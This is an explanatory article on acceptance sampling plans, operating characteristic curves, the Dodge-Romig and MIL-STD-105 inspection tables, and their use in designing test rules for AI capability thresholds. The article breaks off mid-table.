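# Acceptance sampling plans and operating characteristic curves for threshold tests

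## What a sampling plan is and what its operating characteristic curve shows

Acceptance sampling is a branch of statistical quality control. An inspector examines a sample of items from a batch, counts the bad ones, and uses that count to accept or reject the whole batch. The method is useful when testing every item would destroy them all, cost too much or take too long. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, part of the engineering statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of an army that can't test-fire every bullet, because none would be left to ship, but might discover duds in battle if it tested none.

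An inspector may reject a good batch or accept a bad one because the sample happens to be unrepresentative. The operating characteristic curve, or OC curve, shows how likely these errors are by giving the probability that the inspector will accept the batch for every possible value of its true quality. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories, where most of the field's vocabulary began in the 1920s, called these curves "probability of acceptance curves". According to the textbook *Statistical Quality Control*, the present name came from Colonel H. H. Zornig, a non-statistician who directed the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories just before the Second World War.

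An OC curve can describe any rule that turns a count of trials into a yes or a no, whether or not it is used in a factory. This includes the rules AI developers use to decide whether a model has become capable enough to need stronger safeguards.

### Lots, defects and the plan (n, c)

A lot is the batch under inspection, a definite quantity of product made under conditions uniform enough to treat it as one thing. An item in the lot is defective if it fails its specification in some respect. Specifications often include a safety margin, so a "defective" item may work perfectly well, and *Statistical Quality Control* mentions that the difference between this technical sense and the everyday one has caused confusion in product liability lawsuits. The inspector takes a random sample, in which every item in the lot has the same chance of selection.

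A single sampling plan, written (n, c), consists of a sample size n and an acceptance number c. The inspector examines n items, accepts the lot if at most c are defective, and otherwise rejects it. These plans are the most common and the easiest to use, according to NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, though other types need fewer items on average.

### The probability of acceptance

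Suppose that a fraction p of the items is defective, and that the lot is so large that removing the sample hardly changes what remains. Each item drawn is then defective with probability p, whatever the other items turned out to be. Any particular order of results with d defective items and n − d good ones has probability $p^d(1-p)^{n-d}$, and the number of such orders, written $\binom{n}{d}$, is $n!/(d!(n-d)!)$. Multiplying the two gives the binomial probability of exactly d defectives. The plan accepts when d is 0, 1, 2 or anything up to c, so the probability of acceptance is the sum of those terms:

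$$P_a(p)=\sum_{d=0}^{c}\binom{n}{d}\,p^d(1-p)^{n-d}$$

Under the plan (52, 3), the chances of finding none, one, two and three defectives in a sample from a lot that is 3% defective are 20.5%, 33.0%, 26.0% and 13.4%. Their sum, 93%, is the chance that the lot is accepted. Repeating the calculation for other values of p traces the whole curve. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* reports that this plan accepts 99.8% of lots that are 1% defective, 73.9% at 5% defective, 50.2% at 7%, 22.3% at 10% and 11.5% at 12%. The curve falls gradually around 5.8%, the rate given by three defectives in 52, and a lot that is 8% defective is still accepted 39% of the time.

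The binomial sum treats the lot as inexhaustible. In a lot of N items of which D are defective, each defective item the inspector draws leaves one fewer behind, and the exact probability is hypergeometric:

$$P_a=\sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{D}{i}\binom{N-D}{n-i}\bigg/\binom{N}{n}$$

Type A sampling assesses the quality of one finite lot, D/N, so the hypergeometric formula applies. Type B sampling assesses the quality of a continuing process, which is the long-run proportion p of defective items it produces. For Type B, SAS's *Types of Sampling Plans* prescribes the binomial formula.

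The hypergeometric and binomial formulas usually agree closely. For the plan (20, 0) and a lot of 1,000 that is 5% defective, *Statistical Quality Control* gives an acceptance probability of 0.355 by the hypergeometric and 0.358 by the binomial. The formulas diverge when the sample is a large fraction of the lot. If the 20 items come from a lot of 50 with five defective items, the acceptance probability is 0.067, but the binomial formula gives 0.122.

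The protection a plan gives therefore depends on the number of items inspected and hardly at all on their share of the lot. Firms once commonly inspected a fixed percentage of each lot, often with c = 0, because they believed that a constant percentage gave constant protection. The textbook calculates how often a 10% sample leads to acceptance of lots that are 4% defective: 81% of the time when the lot holds 50 items, 65% when it holds 100, 42% when it holds 200, and under 2% when it holds 1,000. A producer of such goods could have improved the chance of acceptance by shipping in smaller lots.

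### Two points on the curve, and two risks

Buyers and sellers do not usually argue about a whole curve. They settle two points on it.

The acceptable quality level (AQL) is the fraction defective that a plan should nearly always accept. The probability of rejecting a lot exactly at that level is the producer's risk, α, since the producer suffers when good work comes back. At the other end lies the lot tolerance percent defective (LTPD), the percentage defective that a plan should rarely accept, and the probability of accepting a lot exactly at that level is the consumer's risk, β. In symbols:

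$$P_a(\text{AQL})=1-\alpha,\qquad P_a(\text{LTPD})=\beta$$

The usual values are 5% for the producer's risk and 10% for the consumer's, according to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a chapter on designing such plans in software. These values are conventions, and NIST puts the typical range for both risks at 1% to 20%. The 10% comes from Bell Telephone's inspection tables, where the LTPD originated. *Some Fundamental Concepts in Acceptance Sampling*, a chapter of the textbook already cited, notes that the term "LTPD" can properly be used with any stated consumer's risk. The AQL became the index of military schemes for inspecting a stream of lots from one supplier.

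The plan (52, 3) has a 5% producer's risk at about 2.7% defective and a 10% consumer's risk at about 12.4%. Lots between those two values have between a 95% and a 10% chance of acceptance. It is up to the parties to decide whether that is tolerable, and they can also choose acceptable risks and quality levels first, then calculate a plan from them. The *Information document for the General guidelines on sampling (CXG 50-2004)*, which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization hosts for the international food trade, states that the two quality levels and the two risks together determine a plan.

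The pair of equations has no direct solution, so a computer searches for n and c. Both must be whole numbers, so the resulting plan seldom meets the targets exactly. *Attribute Sampling Plans* sets targets of 95% acceptance at 5% defective and 20% acceptance at 15% defective, in lots of 500, and the search gives n = 51 and c = 5. The binomial formula gives acceptance probabilities of 95.9% and 20.3% for that plan.

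### The ideal curve, and what n and c do

A perfect plan would accept every lot at or below the AQL and reject every lot above it. Its curve would be a step, at 100% up to the AQL and at zero beyond it. O'Reilly's *Operating Characteristic Curves* notes that only complete inspection produces this shape. With n = N and c equal to the number of defectives that the AQL allows, the inspector knows the true count. If some items go unexamined, a lot with one defective too many can yield the same sample as a lot with the permitted number. A continuing process cannot be completely inspected, even in principle, because it can always produce another item, so its curve can grow steeper indefinitely but never become a step.

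The binomial formula shows what each of the two numbers contributes.

| Plan | Accepts lots 3% defective | Accepts lots 10% defective |
|---|---|---|
| (52, 3) | 93.0% | 22.3% |
| (52, 4) | 98.0% | 39.5% |
| (104, 3) | 62.0% | 0.6% |
| (104, 6) | 96.3% | 9.5% |

Raising c alone shifts the curve to the right. The plan becomes more likely to accept any lot, good or bad, so the producer's risk falls and the consumer's risk rises. Raising n alone shifts the curve to the left and has the opposite effect. To reduce both risks at once, the inspector has to raise n and c together, which costs money. In the example from *Attribute Sampling Plans*, lowering the upper level from 15% to 8% defective, with the same two risks, changes the plan from (51, 5) to (226, 15), which means inspecting nearly half the lot.

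For a given n, setting c to zero gives the strictest plan. The acceptance probability reduces to $(1-p)^n$, so the curve falls as soon as p rises above zero, with no flat section where good lots are almost always accepted. But if n is small, the plan can still accept many bad lots. For example, the plan (5, 0), applied to lots of 50, accepts a lot that is 12% defective about half the time.

### From lots to AI models

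A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability that triggers stronger safeguards or other action. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies committed to setting thresholds for intolerable risk. An accompanying requirement, quoted in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), is that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published safety policies and includes capability thresholds among the elements those policies share. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a recent example, centres on capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks.

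The threshold is separate from the test. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework provided for "early warning evaluations", each with its own "alert threshold". Like c in a sampling plan, the alert threshold is a cutoff on observed results, whereas the capability level concerns what the model can really do.

That second quantity has to be a number before anyone can draw a curve. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that a threshold for finding software vulnerabilities might be a test score, a count of vulnerabilities found from a given list, or performance at "high-school level". The last can't be used as a horizontal axis until someone translates it into a rate. The simplest rate is the true success rate, which is the share of attempts the model would complete if attempts under the same conditions went on forever. Using this rate treats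 the model as a process in the Type B sense, so the binomial formula applies.

| Inspection of lots | Evaluation of an AI model |
|---|---|
| Item inspected | One attempt at a test task |
| Defect | A success on the task |
| True fraction defective | True success rate |
| Accept the lot | Verdict "threshold not crossed" |
| Reject the lot | Verdict "threshold crossed" |
| AQL | Lower level, p0 |
| LTPD | Upper level, p1 |
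| Producer's risk | Probability of a false alarm |
| Consumer's risk | Probability of a missed crossing |

A model's success on a hard hacking exercise counts as a defect, like a cracked casting in a lot, even though the model has performed well. The level p0 is the true success rate at which a rule should rarely declare a crossing, and p1 is the rate at which it should nearly always do so. The range between them is an indifference zone, where either verdict is tolerable. Choosing the two levels is a policy decision because both errors have consequences. Gekker and colleagues observe that a missed capability can lead to decisions with serious risks, while an over-strict evaluation needlessly constrains useful models and may lose credibility by the time a real danger appears.

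The event of interest in AI evaluation is a crossing, so it is more natural to plot the probability of declaring one. This crossing curve is one minus the OC curve, with true capability on the horizontal axis, and it rises as capability increases. Later sections use this form for the AI rules.

### Twenty attempts

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 20 independent attempts at a task and declares the threshold crossed if the model succeeds 10 or more times. This is the sampling plan (20, 9), because 9 is the most successes the model can have without the evaluator declaring the threshold crossed.

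| True success rate | "Not crossed" (OC curve) | "Crossed" (crossing curve) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95% | 5% |
| 40% | 76% | 24% |
| 50% | 41% | 59% |
| 60% | 13% | 87% |
| 70% | 2% | 98% |

With p0 at 30% and p1 at 70%, this rule performs respectably, giving false alarms 5% of the time and missing 2% of crossings. With p0 at 40% and p1 at 60%, the same rule gives a false alarm in nearly one case out of four and misses about one crossing in eight. A rule's false alarm rate is therefore not very informative unless it is reported with the true success rate it belongs to.

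A cutoff of 10 in 20 does not reliably show whether a model succeeds at least half the time when its true success rate is near 50%. A model at exactly 50% gets the verdict "crossed" about 59% of the time. This is more than half only because a result of exactly 10, which occurs 18% of the time, counts as a crossing.

Some AI safety tests amount to plans with c = 0, since they count a run with no harmful outputs as a pass. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, tabulates how often a model passes such a test at various true rates of harmful output. With 520 prompts, a model passes 0.5% of the time if it produces harm once in 100 responses, 59.4% if once in 1,000, and 94.9% if once in 10,000. These are points on an OC curve, although Kaur does not use that term.

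All the figures for both tests assume that the attempts are independent, but in AI tests they often aren't. Test writers commonly produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that handles one prompt in such a family tends to handle the others. The standard correction divides n by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation within it. Kaur calculates that with families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, a test provides as much information as one with 29% as many independent prompts. The loss is greater when an expert adapts each question to the last answer. Kaur counts a hundred such questions as one trial, and a second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed.

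### Three things that look like an OC curve

Everything in the table for the 20-attempt rule could be calculated before any model made an attempt, because the curve depends only on the rule. A confidence interval also depends on the number of successes. If a model succeeds in 10 of 20 attempts, the exact 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 27% to 73%, and a different count would have given a different interval. The interval is an estimate, whereas NIST stresses that acceptance sampling is meant to decide about a lot, not to estimate its quality. An evaluator who has only the interval learns how weak the test was after running it, but the curve shows this while there is still time to add attempts or move the cutoff.

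The curve gives the chance of each verdict for a known quality, not the probability that a particular model has crossed the threshold. Inferring the likely quality from a verdict also requires a prior distribution, which is an assumption about how common each quality is before testing. FAO's document treats the two questions separately, and its example of the plan (20, 0) shows how much the answers can differ. A lot that is 10% defective passes this plan 12% of the time. But if the lots on offer follow a certain prior with an average of 10% defective, a lot that has passed has less than a 5% chance of being worse than 10% defective.

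The same happens with the 20 attempts. Suppose every model has a true success rate of either 30% or 70%. If half of them are at 70%, a verdict of "crossed" is right 95% of the time. If only one in ten is at 70%, the verdict is right 69% of the time, even though the rule and its curve are the same.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, despite its similar name, plots the share of real cases detected against the share of false alarms as the cutoff varies, with two populations held fixed. For models with true success rates of 30% and 70%, a cutoff of 8 successes in 20 gives 23% false alarms and 99.9% detection, a cutoff of 10 gives 5% and 98%, and a cutoff of 12 gives 0.5% and 89%. *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) describes the same tradeoff for sensors that monitor structures for damage. A lower cutoff catches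 more damage but raises more false alarms, so a comparison of two inspection methods is fair only at equal false alarm rates. An ROC curve helps in choosing a cutoff when there are only two kinds of case to tell apart. It has no axis for true capability, so the curve for these two models doesn't show how often a model at 50% would reach the cutoff.

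## Bell Telephone's inspection tables, 1924 to 1941

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories wanted to know how little inspection would still protect a buyer from bad lots. They worked with Western Electric, which made equipment for the Bell telephone system. Dodge trained as an electrical engineer, and Romig taught physics and mathematics before he joined in 1926. In the American Society for Quality's profile *Harold F. Dodge*, Dodge recalls "great pressures to save money" and to keep the methods simple. For one routine check, he and his colleagues proposed samples of five instead of four because it is easier to divide by five.

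The lot tolerance percent defective (LTPD) and the consumer's risk date from 1924. A second kind of guarantee, the average outgoing quality limit, followed in 1927. Dodge and Romig published the method in 1929 and four sets of ready-made tables in 1941. Mary Torrey and Ruth Bender did most of the computing. *Using Double Sampling Inspection in a Manufacturing Plant* (1942) reports that Western Electric had used the tables for about fifteen years, and credits sampling with less inspection time, less scrap and more uniform quality.

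### A risk that needs no forecast

A buyer would most like a promise that only a small share of the lots delivered will be bad. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, split that share into the probability that the producer submits a bad lot and the probability that the inspector passes it. They dropped the first because nobody could be sure that a producer's performance would stay the same. The second has an upper limit, called the consumer's risk, that holds whatever the producer does. Lots worse than the tolerance level are less likely to pass than lots at that level, so the same limit applies to them.

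This guarantee is weaker than the one the buyer wanted. If the consumer's risk is 10% and a producer submits only lots at the tolerance level, one in ten will pass on the sample, and every lot that passes will be at that level. As with the 20-attempt rule, the share of wrong decisions depends on the mix of lots submitted, and Dodge and Romig designed their method for use when that mix is unknown.

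### The cheapest plan for lots of 1,000

Many plans have the same consumer's risk, because the inspector can allow more defects by examining more pieces. For each acceptance number c, some sample size n brings the risk to the chosen value. Dodge and Romig chose among these plans by the total amount of inspection.

The total includes more than the sample. Under their procedure, an inspector who finds more than c defects goes on to examine every remaining piece in the lot. If the lot has N pieces and the usual fraction defective is $\bar p$, which they called the process average, the expected number of pieces inspected per lot is

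$$I=n+(N-n)\,\bigl[1-P_a(\bar p)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the producer's risk, taken here at the process average instead of at an agreed acceptable quality level.

In *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, Dodge and Romig (1941) work through a case with lots of 1,000 pieces, an LTPD of 3%, a consumer's risk of 0.10 and a process average of 0.45% defective.

| Plan (n, c) | Producer's risk | Pieces in sample | Expected pieces in remainder | Expected total per lot |
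|---|---|---|---|---|
| (75, 0) | 0.287 | 75 | 265 | 340 |
| (125, 1) | 0.109 | 125 | 95 | 220 |
| **(170, 2)** | **0.042** | **170** | **35** | **205** |
| (210, 3) | 0.016 | 210 | 13 | 223 |
| (250, 4) | 0.006 | 250 | 5 | 255 |
| (290, 5) | 0.002 | 290 | 1 | 291 |
| (325, 6) | under 0.001 | 325 | 0 | 325 |

The plan with the smallest sample, (75, 0), requires the most inspection overall. Under it, 29% of ordinary lots are inspected completely, which adds 925 pieces each time. Going from (125, 1) to (170, 2) adds 45 pieces to every sample but reduces the average number inspected in the remainders by 60 per lot. The next step, to (210, 3), adds 40 pieces and reduces that average by only 22. So (170, 2) requires the least inspection, at 170 + 830 × 0.042, or about 205 pieces per lot.

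When the process runs normally, almost all the lots that fail under this plan are false alarms. A lot from a process at 0.45% averages four or five defective pieces, well below the tolerance of 30. The producer's risk of 0.042 is therefore a drawback, which Dodge and Romig weighed against the burden of larger samples instead of fixing it in advance at 5% or any other figure.

The best plan uses a smaller sample when the process average is lower. For lots of 801 to 1,000 and the same LTPD, the published table gives (75, 0) if the process average is 0.03% or less, (125, 1) from 0.04% to 0.30%, (170, 2) from 0.31% to 0.60%, and so on up to (290, 5) for 1.21% to 1.50%. If the engineer estimates the process average badly, the factory inspects more pieces than it needs to, but the buyer's protection stays the same. Dodge and Romig advised erring on the high side, since an overestimate wastes less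 inspection than an equal underestimate.

An AI evaluator could separate the two questions in the same way, by first fixing the probability of a missed crossing at p1 and then using a forecast of the model's ability only to choose among the rules that meet it. An optimistic forecast could then cause extra false alarms but couldn't make the test more lenient towards a model that has crossed.

Dodge and Romig computed the consumer's risk for a finite lot and the producer's risk for a continuing process. For a lot of 1,000 with exactly 30 defective pieces, the hypergeometric formula gives the (170, 2) plan a consumer's risk of 9.1%. This is a little under 10% because they used an approximate formula and rounded sample sizes to the nearest five. For a continuing process that is 3% defective, the binomial formula gives 11.3%, the figure that would apply to an AI test.

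### Rectifying inspection and the average outgoing quality limit

In rectifying inspection, inspectors check every piece in a rejected lot and correct or replace the defective ones, so a lot that fails on the sample ends up with no defects. This practice led to the guarantee of 1927, which ASQ's *Harry Romig* credits to Romig. The guarantee limits the average fraction defective in all the product that leaves inspection, whatever the quality of the product coming in.

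If incoming lots have a fraction defective p, defects survive only in the unsampled part of accepted lots, so the average outgoing quality is

$$\text{AOQ}(p)=p\,P_a(p)\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)$$

The binomial formula gives these results for (170, 2) and lots of 1,000:

| Incoming defective | Lots accepted on the sample | Average pieces inspected per lot | Outgoing defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45% | 95.8% | 205 | 0.36% |
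| 1% | 75.8% | 371 | 0.63% |
| 1.34% | 60.1% | 501 | 0.67% |
| 2% | 33.7% | 720 | 0.56% |
| 3% | 11.3% | 906 | 0.28% |
| 5% | 0.8% | 993 | 0.03% |

Outgoing quality is worst when incoming quality is middling, because good product has few defects to let through and inspectors screen nearly all of the very bad product. The peak outgoing defect rate, 0.67%, is the average outgoing quality limit (AOQL), and it matches the 1941 table. Dodge and Romig recommended choosing plans by AOQL when lots are mixed in a common storeroom, and by LTPD when the quality of each individual lot matters.

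They also found that the actual outgoing average rarely exceeded half the AOQL over the long run. When quality slipped, the cost of inspection rose, and the manufacturing department had a reason to find the cause.

Western Electric's *Statistical Quality Control Handbook* (1956) warns of several ways to lose the guarantee. Some departments used AOQL plans for destructive tests, or for purchased goods that they returned to the supplier if rejected, and did not intend to inspect the rejected lots completely. Others sent accepted lots to one customer and repaired lots to another. The first customer could receive highly defective product, because the limit depends on perfect lots diluting the imperfect ones. Even a delay in repair could make the stock in the storeroom temporarily worse than the AOQL.

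The handbook also points out that a "2% AOQL" plan can reject product that is 2% defective, contrary to a common belief among production staff. For lots of about 1,000, the plans (18, 0), (40, 1), (65, 2) and (90, 3) all have an AOQL of 2%, but they reject about 30%, 19%, 14% and 11% of lots that are 2% defective. To have about 98% of its lots accepted, a department would have to get down to 0.1% defective under (18, 0), but only to 1.1% under (90, 3). Western Electric therefore told its engineers to plot the OC curve of any plan they chose.

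### Why a single AI model has no outgoing average

Rectification requires a finite lot whose remaining pieces someone can inspect and repair. An AI model can attempt a task any number of times, so an evaluator who sees too many successes can't inspect all the remaining attempts or remove the successes one by one, as an inspector replaces cracked castings. A verdict of "crossed" may lead to stronger safeguards, which can make the model less dangerous to deploy but don't change its underlying ability. If the developer retrains the model to remove the ability, the retrained model is a new process with an unknown success rate and needs a new test.

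The AOQL also describes an average over a long run of mixed lots, so it doesn't fit a decision about a single model. Such a decision resembles the case for which Dodge and Romig recommended the LTPD tables, so the consumer's risk does apply to AI thresholds.

In AI development, labelled data can come in lots. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) applies acceptance sampling to batches of labelled data, where a defect is a wrong label. A team that rejects a batch could check every label, correct the wrong ones and return the batch to the dataset, so an AOQL would make sense. A stored collection of a model's responses is also finite, but inspecting all of them may cost too much. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) calls reviewing every generated response by hand "prohibitively expensive".

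### A count that selects an action

Dodge and Romig wrote that they used the number of defects in a sample to decide "what action should be taken", not to "estimate" the quality of the lot. They said the whole procedure produced the desired result when it was used repeatedly.

Under the plan (170, 2), an inspector accepts the lot whether the sample contains no defects or two, although the observed rates are 0% and 1.2%. Three defects in 170 is 1.8%, well below the tolerance of 3%, but the inspector still screens the lot. The cutoff has to be this low to catch nine out of ten lots that really are at 3%. Similarly, an AI evaluation rule with a low missed-crossing rate may return "crossed" for a model whose observed success rate is below p1. That verdict is an instruction to act as if the model had crossed, and a developer who reported it as a measurement of the model's ability would mislead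 readers.

Dodge and Romig did use the same counts for estimation, but over many lots. To estimate the process average, they suggested tabulating the observed fraction defective for at least the previous 25 lots and checking whether the variation looked random. If it did, and conditions seemed likely to continue, the engineer could take the average.

In *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction*, Ronald Fisher (1955) objected to extending this way of thinking to research. He held that people who treated significance tests as a kind of acceptance procedure had misunderstood them, and he attacked the phrase "repeated sampling from the same population", among others. The phrase describes what happens in a factory, where new lots keep arriving. An AI model may face its threshold test only once, so the repetitions behind a 10% risk are hypothetical. The risk is still useful for choosing a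 rule, because the developer has to act on the result one way or the other. Fisher's objection is stronger when someone cites the verdict as a scientific finding about what the model can do, because readers then need the count and an interval as well.

### What the tables assume

The tables require random samples. Dodge and Romig describe numbering chips to match the pieces in a lot, mixing them thoroughly in a bowl and drawing one for each piece to be inspected. If a lot seems to consist of layers of different quality, the inspector should sample at random from each layer in proportion to its size. AI evaluators can rarely sample tasks this way for a broad capability, because nobody has a list of all the tasks it covers.

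Lots should also be uniform. With a random sample, the consumer's risk holds even for a mixed lot, but the lot's overall fraction defective may not describe any of its parts well. For example, if a test suite combines easy and hard tasks, a success rate of 50% could mean that the model solves every easy task and no hard ones.

Uniformity from one lot to the next matters less. The calculation that minimizes inspection assumes a steady process, but Dodge and Romig state that the tables are safe to use whether or not quality is well controlled. The AOQL also holds when quality varies between lots, because an average over lots of different quality can't exceed the peak of the outgoing curve. The AOQL depends more on stability in a plan that Dodge later devised for continuous production, where inspectors check every unit until enough in a row are good and then check only a fraction. Dodge derived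 that plan's limit for a stable process. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without stability, but a different one from Dodge's.

The theory also assumes that inspectors never miss a defect. If inspectors using (170, 2) missed one defective piece in ten, the consumer's risk at 3% defective would rise from 9% to about 14%, and the lots they screened would no longer be free of defects. Graders of AI tests fail some good answers as well as passing some bad ones, which complicates the calculation further.

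Finally, Dodge and Romig assumed that the buyer could tolerate some defects. They cautioned that sampling might be unsuitable for characteristics vital to a product's function when it was feasible to inspect every unit. Capability thresholds often concern severe harms, but an evaluator can't inspect every possible attempt, so they have to decide from a sample.

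## Military Standard 105 and inspection of a stream of lots

The Bell tables limit the buyer's risk on each lot separately. Military purchasing in the Second World War led to protection that builds up over a series of lots from the same supplier. In December 1940, at the War Department's request, the American Standards Association began a project on statistical quality control with Harold Dodge as chairman of its committee, according to the Deming Institute's *Application of Statistical Methods in 1940*. W. Edwards Deming, a statistician at the Bureau of the Census who later became a prominent critic of acceptance sampling, was a member. In 1942 Dodge and Romig completed a set of sampling tables for Army Ordnance, and the armed services learned to use them in intensive training courses.

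### Why the wartime tables start from the AQL

Manufacturers resisted sampling at first because they feared that the military would take a small sample, find one or two defects and return an entire lot of good product, as Stanley Marash recounts in a 2001 column for Quality Digest. The fear was reasonable under plans designed around the LTPD. The Bell plan (170, 2), which has an LTPD of 3%, rejects about one lot in four from a process that is 1% defective.

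The military tables list plans by AQL instead, so the buyer starts from the end of the curve that protects the supplier. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963) defines the AQL as the highest percent defective that is satisfactory as a process average, and states that the plans will accept "the great majority" of lots from a supplier who meets it. The drawback, Marash notes, was that many lots with a percent defective between the AQL and the LTPD were accepted too.

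Marash credits the change to a wartime group at Columbia University, but *Introduction Historical Background*, a textbook chapter on quality control, describes the 1942 Ordnance tables as already using an AQL. According to the chapter, when lots were worse than the AQL, the Ordnance scheme automatically made inspection stricter, and the supplier had to bear the cost of the many lots that were returned.

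Some people took the AQL as permission to ship a certain number of defects. Under the 1963 text, a supplier may not "supply knowingly any defective unit", and the 1989 edition drops the word "knowingly".

### From MIL-STD-105A to the current standards

The Army and Navy had separate schemes during the war. MIL-STD-105A, issued in 1950, was a compromise between them, according to Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024). Revision B followed in 1958, C in 1961, D in 1963 and E in 1989. A working group from the United States, Britain and Canada wrote 105D, in which the tables reached their final form. *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982) reports that much of the theory behind 105D came directly from David Hill and indirectly from Dodge.

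The Department of Defense cancelled 105E on 27 February 1995. The notice, listed in EverySpec's *MIL-STD-105E (NOTICE 1), MILITARY STANDARD*, refers future buyers to a civilian standard such as ANSI/ASQC Z1.4. *Preservation of the Military Standards for Acceptance Sampling* (Fortini, 2026) attributes the cancellation to a federal policy of preferring voluntary industry standards to the government's own. Industry kept using 105E, and the standards body ASTM preserves a version of the text.

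The American successor to Military Standard 105 is ANSI/ASQ Z1.4, which has the same basic tables. ASQ lists the 2003 edition, reaffirmed in 2018, as current, and Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, reports plans to revise it. The international successor is ISO 2859-1. Its third edition, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO, 2026), appeared in January 2026 and adds a procedure for leaving some lots from well-qualified producers uninspected. It also replaces the printed OC curve for each plan with instructions for constructing one, so a buyer who wants to see an individual plan's risks now has to calculate them. In both standards, "AQL" stands for "acceptance quality limit".

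### Looking up a plan for lots of 1,201 to 3,200

Suppose a buyer expects a series of lots of about 2,000 items and sets the AQL at 1.5%. At inspection level II, the usual one, the first table gives lots of 1,201 to 3,200 items the code letter K, which means a sample of 125. In the table for normal inspection, the acceptance number for K at this AQL is 5, so the plan is (125, 5). The table for tightened inspection gives (125, 3).

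A sample from a process exactly at the AQL contains 1.9 defects on average, and it takes six to reject the lot. The binomial formula therefore gives a 98.8% chance of acceptance. The supplier has little to fear, but the plan is also lenient towards worse product. It accepts 83% of lots from a process at 3% defective, twice the AQL, and 40% at 5%. The chance of acceptance falls to about 10% only near 7.4%, almost five times the AQL. (The military tables use the Poisson approximation for samples above 80, which gives 10.0% at that point. The binomial gives 9.3%.)

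The buyer's protection depends on the sample size as well as the AQL. For lots of 26 to 50 items, the same AQL and inspection level give the plan (8, 0). That plan accepts 89% of lots from a process at 1.5% defective and 10% of lots from a process at 25%. In 1963 the Department of Defense told users that the AQL alone "does not describe the protection to the consumer for individual lots" and referred them to the OC curve.

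Buyers can also look up a double sampling plan with nearly the same curve as (125, 5). *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes one in which the inspector takes 80 items, accepts the lot if at most two are defective, and rejects it if five or more are. If three or four are defective, the inspector takes another 80 and accepts the lot if the two samples together contain at most six defective items. For a process at the AQL, the inspector checks an average of 89 items per lot instead of 125.

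### The switching rules

The buyer's remaining protection comes from the rules for changing plans. In the last military edition, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), they work as follows:

- Inspection starts on the normal plan. If inspectors reject two lots within any five consecutive lots, they change to the tightened plan.
- Five acceptances in a row on the tightened plan return the supplier to normal inspection.
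- If the number of rejected lots on tightened inspection reaches five, sampling under the standard stops until the supplier has corrected the problem. In the 1963 edition it stopped after ten consecutive lots on tightened inspection.
- After ten straight acceptances on the normal plan, with few enough defects in total and production running steadily, inspectors may change to a smaller "reduced" sample. A rejection or an interruption in production ends this privilege.

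Lots that a supplier resubmits after rejection do not count toward a switch between normal and tightened inspection. Inspectors apply the switching rules separately to each class of defect, so a supplier can be on tightened inspection for serious defects and normal inspection for minor ones.

For the lots of 2,000, the reduced plan uses a sample of 50. The inspector accepts the lot if the sample has two or fewer defects and rejects it if there are five or more. If there are three or four, the lot passes, but the next one gets normal inspection.

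### The curve of a whole scheme

A buyer who switches between plans needs an operating characteristic curve for the combination. The simplest case is the quick switching scheme that Romboski proposed in 1969. *Attribute Sampling Plans* works through an example with samples of 20, in which the normal plan (20, 1) allows up to one defective item and the tightened plan (20, 0) allows none. The buyer uses the tightened plan after any rejected lot and the normal plan after any accepted lot.

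This is a Markov chain with two states, meaning that the chance of moving to the other state depends only on the current one. Write $P_N$ and $P_T$ for the probabilities of acceptance under the normal and tightened plans. A stay on normal inspection ends with the first rejection, so it lasts $1/(1-P_N)$ lots on average. A stay on tightened inspection ends with the first acceptance and lasts $1/P_T$ lots. Weighting each plan's probability of acceptance by the share of lots inspected under it gives

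$$P_a=\frac{P_T}{(1-P_N)+P_T}$$

For a process at 8% defective, $P_N$ is 0.517 and $P_T$ is 0.189. Inspection stays normal for about 2.1 lots at a time and tightened for about 5.3, so 28% of lots get the normal plan. The formula also gives 28% for the proportion of lots accepted, because every acceptance puts the next lot on normal inspection.

| True fraction defective | Normal (20, 1) | Tightened (20, 0) | Quick switching scheme |
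|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.3% | 81.8% | 98.0% |
| 2% | 94.0% | 66.8% | 91.8% |
| 5% | 73.6% | 35.8% | 57.6% |
| 8% | 51.7% | 18.9% | 28.1% |
| 15% | 17.6% | 3.9% | 4.5% |

The scheme accepts lots from good suppliers almost as often as the normal plan does, and rejects lots from bad suppliers almost as often as the tightened plan does. It does this without inspecting more items per lot because it also uses the results from earlier lots.

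The military rules have the same two states but longer memories. Stephens and Larson derived the scheme's curve in 1967, leaving out reduced inspection and the stopping rule. If $a$ and $b$ are the average lengths of a stay on normal and tightened inspection, then

$$P_a=\frac{aP_N+bP_T}{a+b},\qquad a=\frac{2-P_N^4}{(1-P_N)(1-P_N^4)},\qquad b=\frac{1-P_T^5}{(1-P_T)P_T^5}$$

The fourth power appears because a rejection stops mattering once the next four lots have passed. The fifth power is the probability of five acceptances in a row, which a supplier needs to leave tightened inspection. For an AQL of 1.5% and lots of 2,000, the formulas give:

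| True fraction defective | Normal (125, 5) | Tightened (125, 3) | Whole scheme | Average lots on normal before the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 98.8% | 88.0% | 98.8% | about 1,900 |
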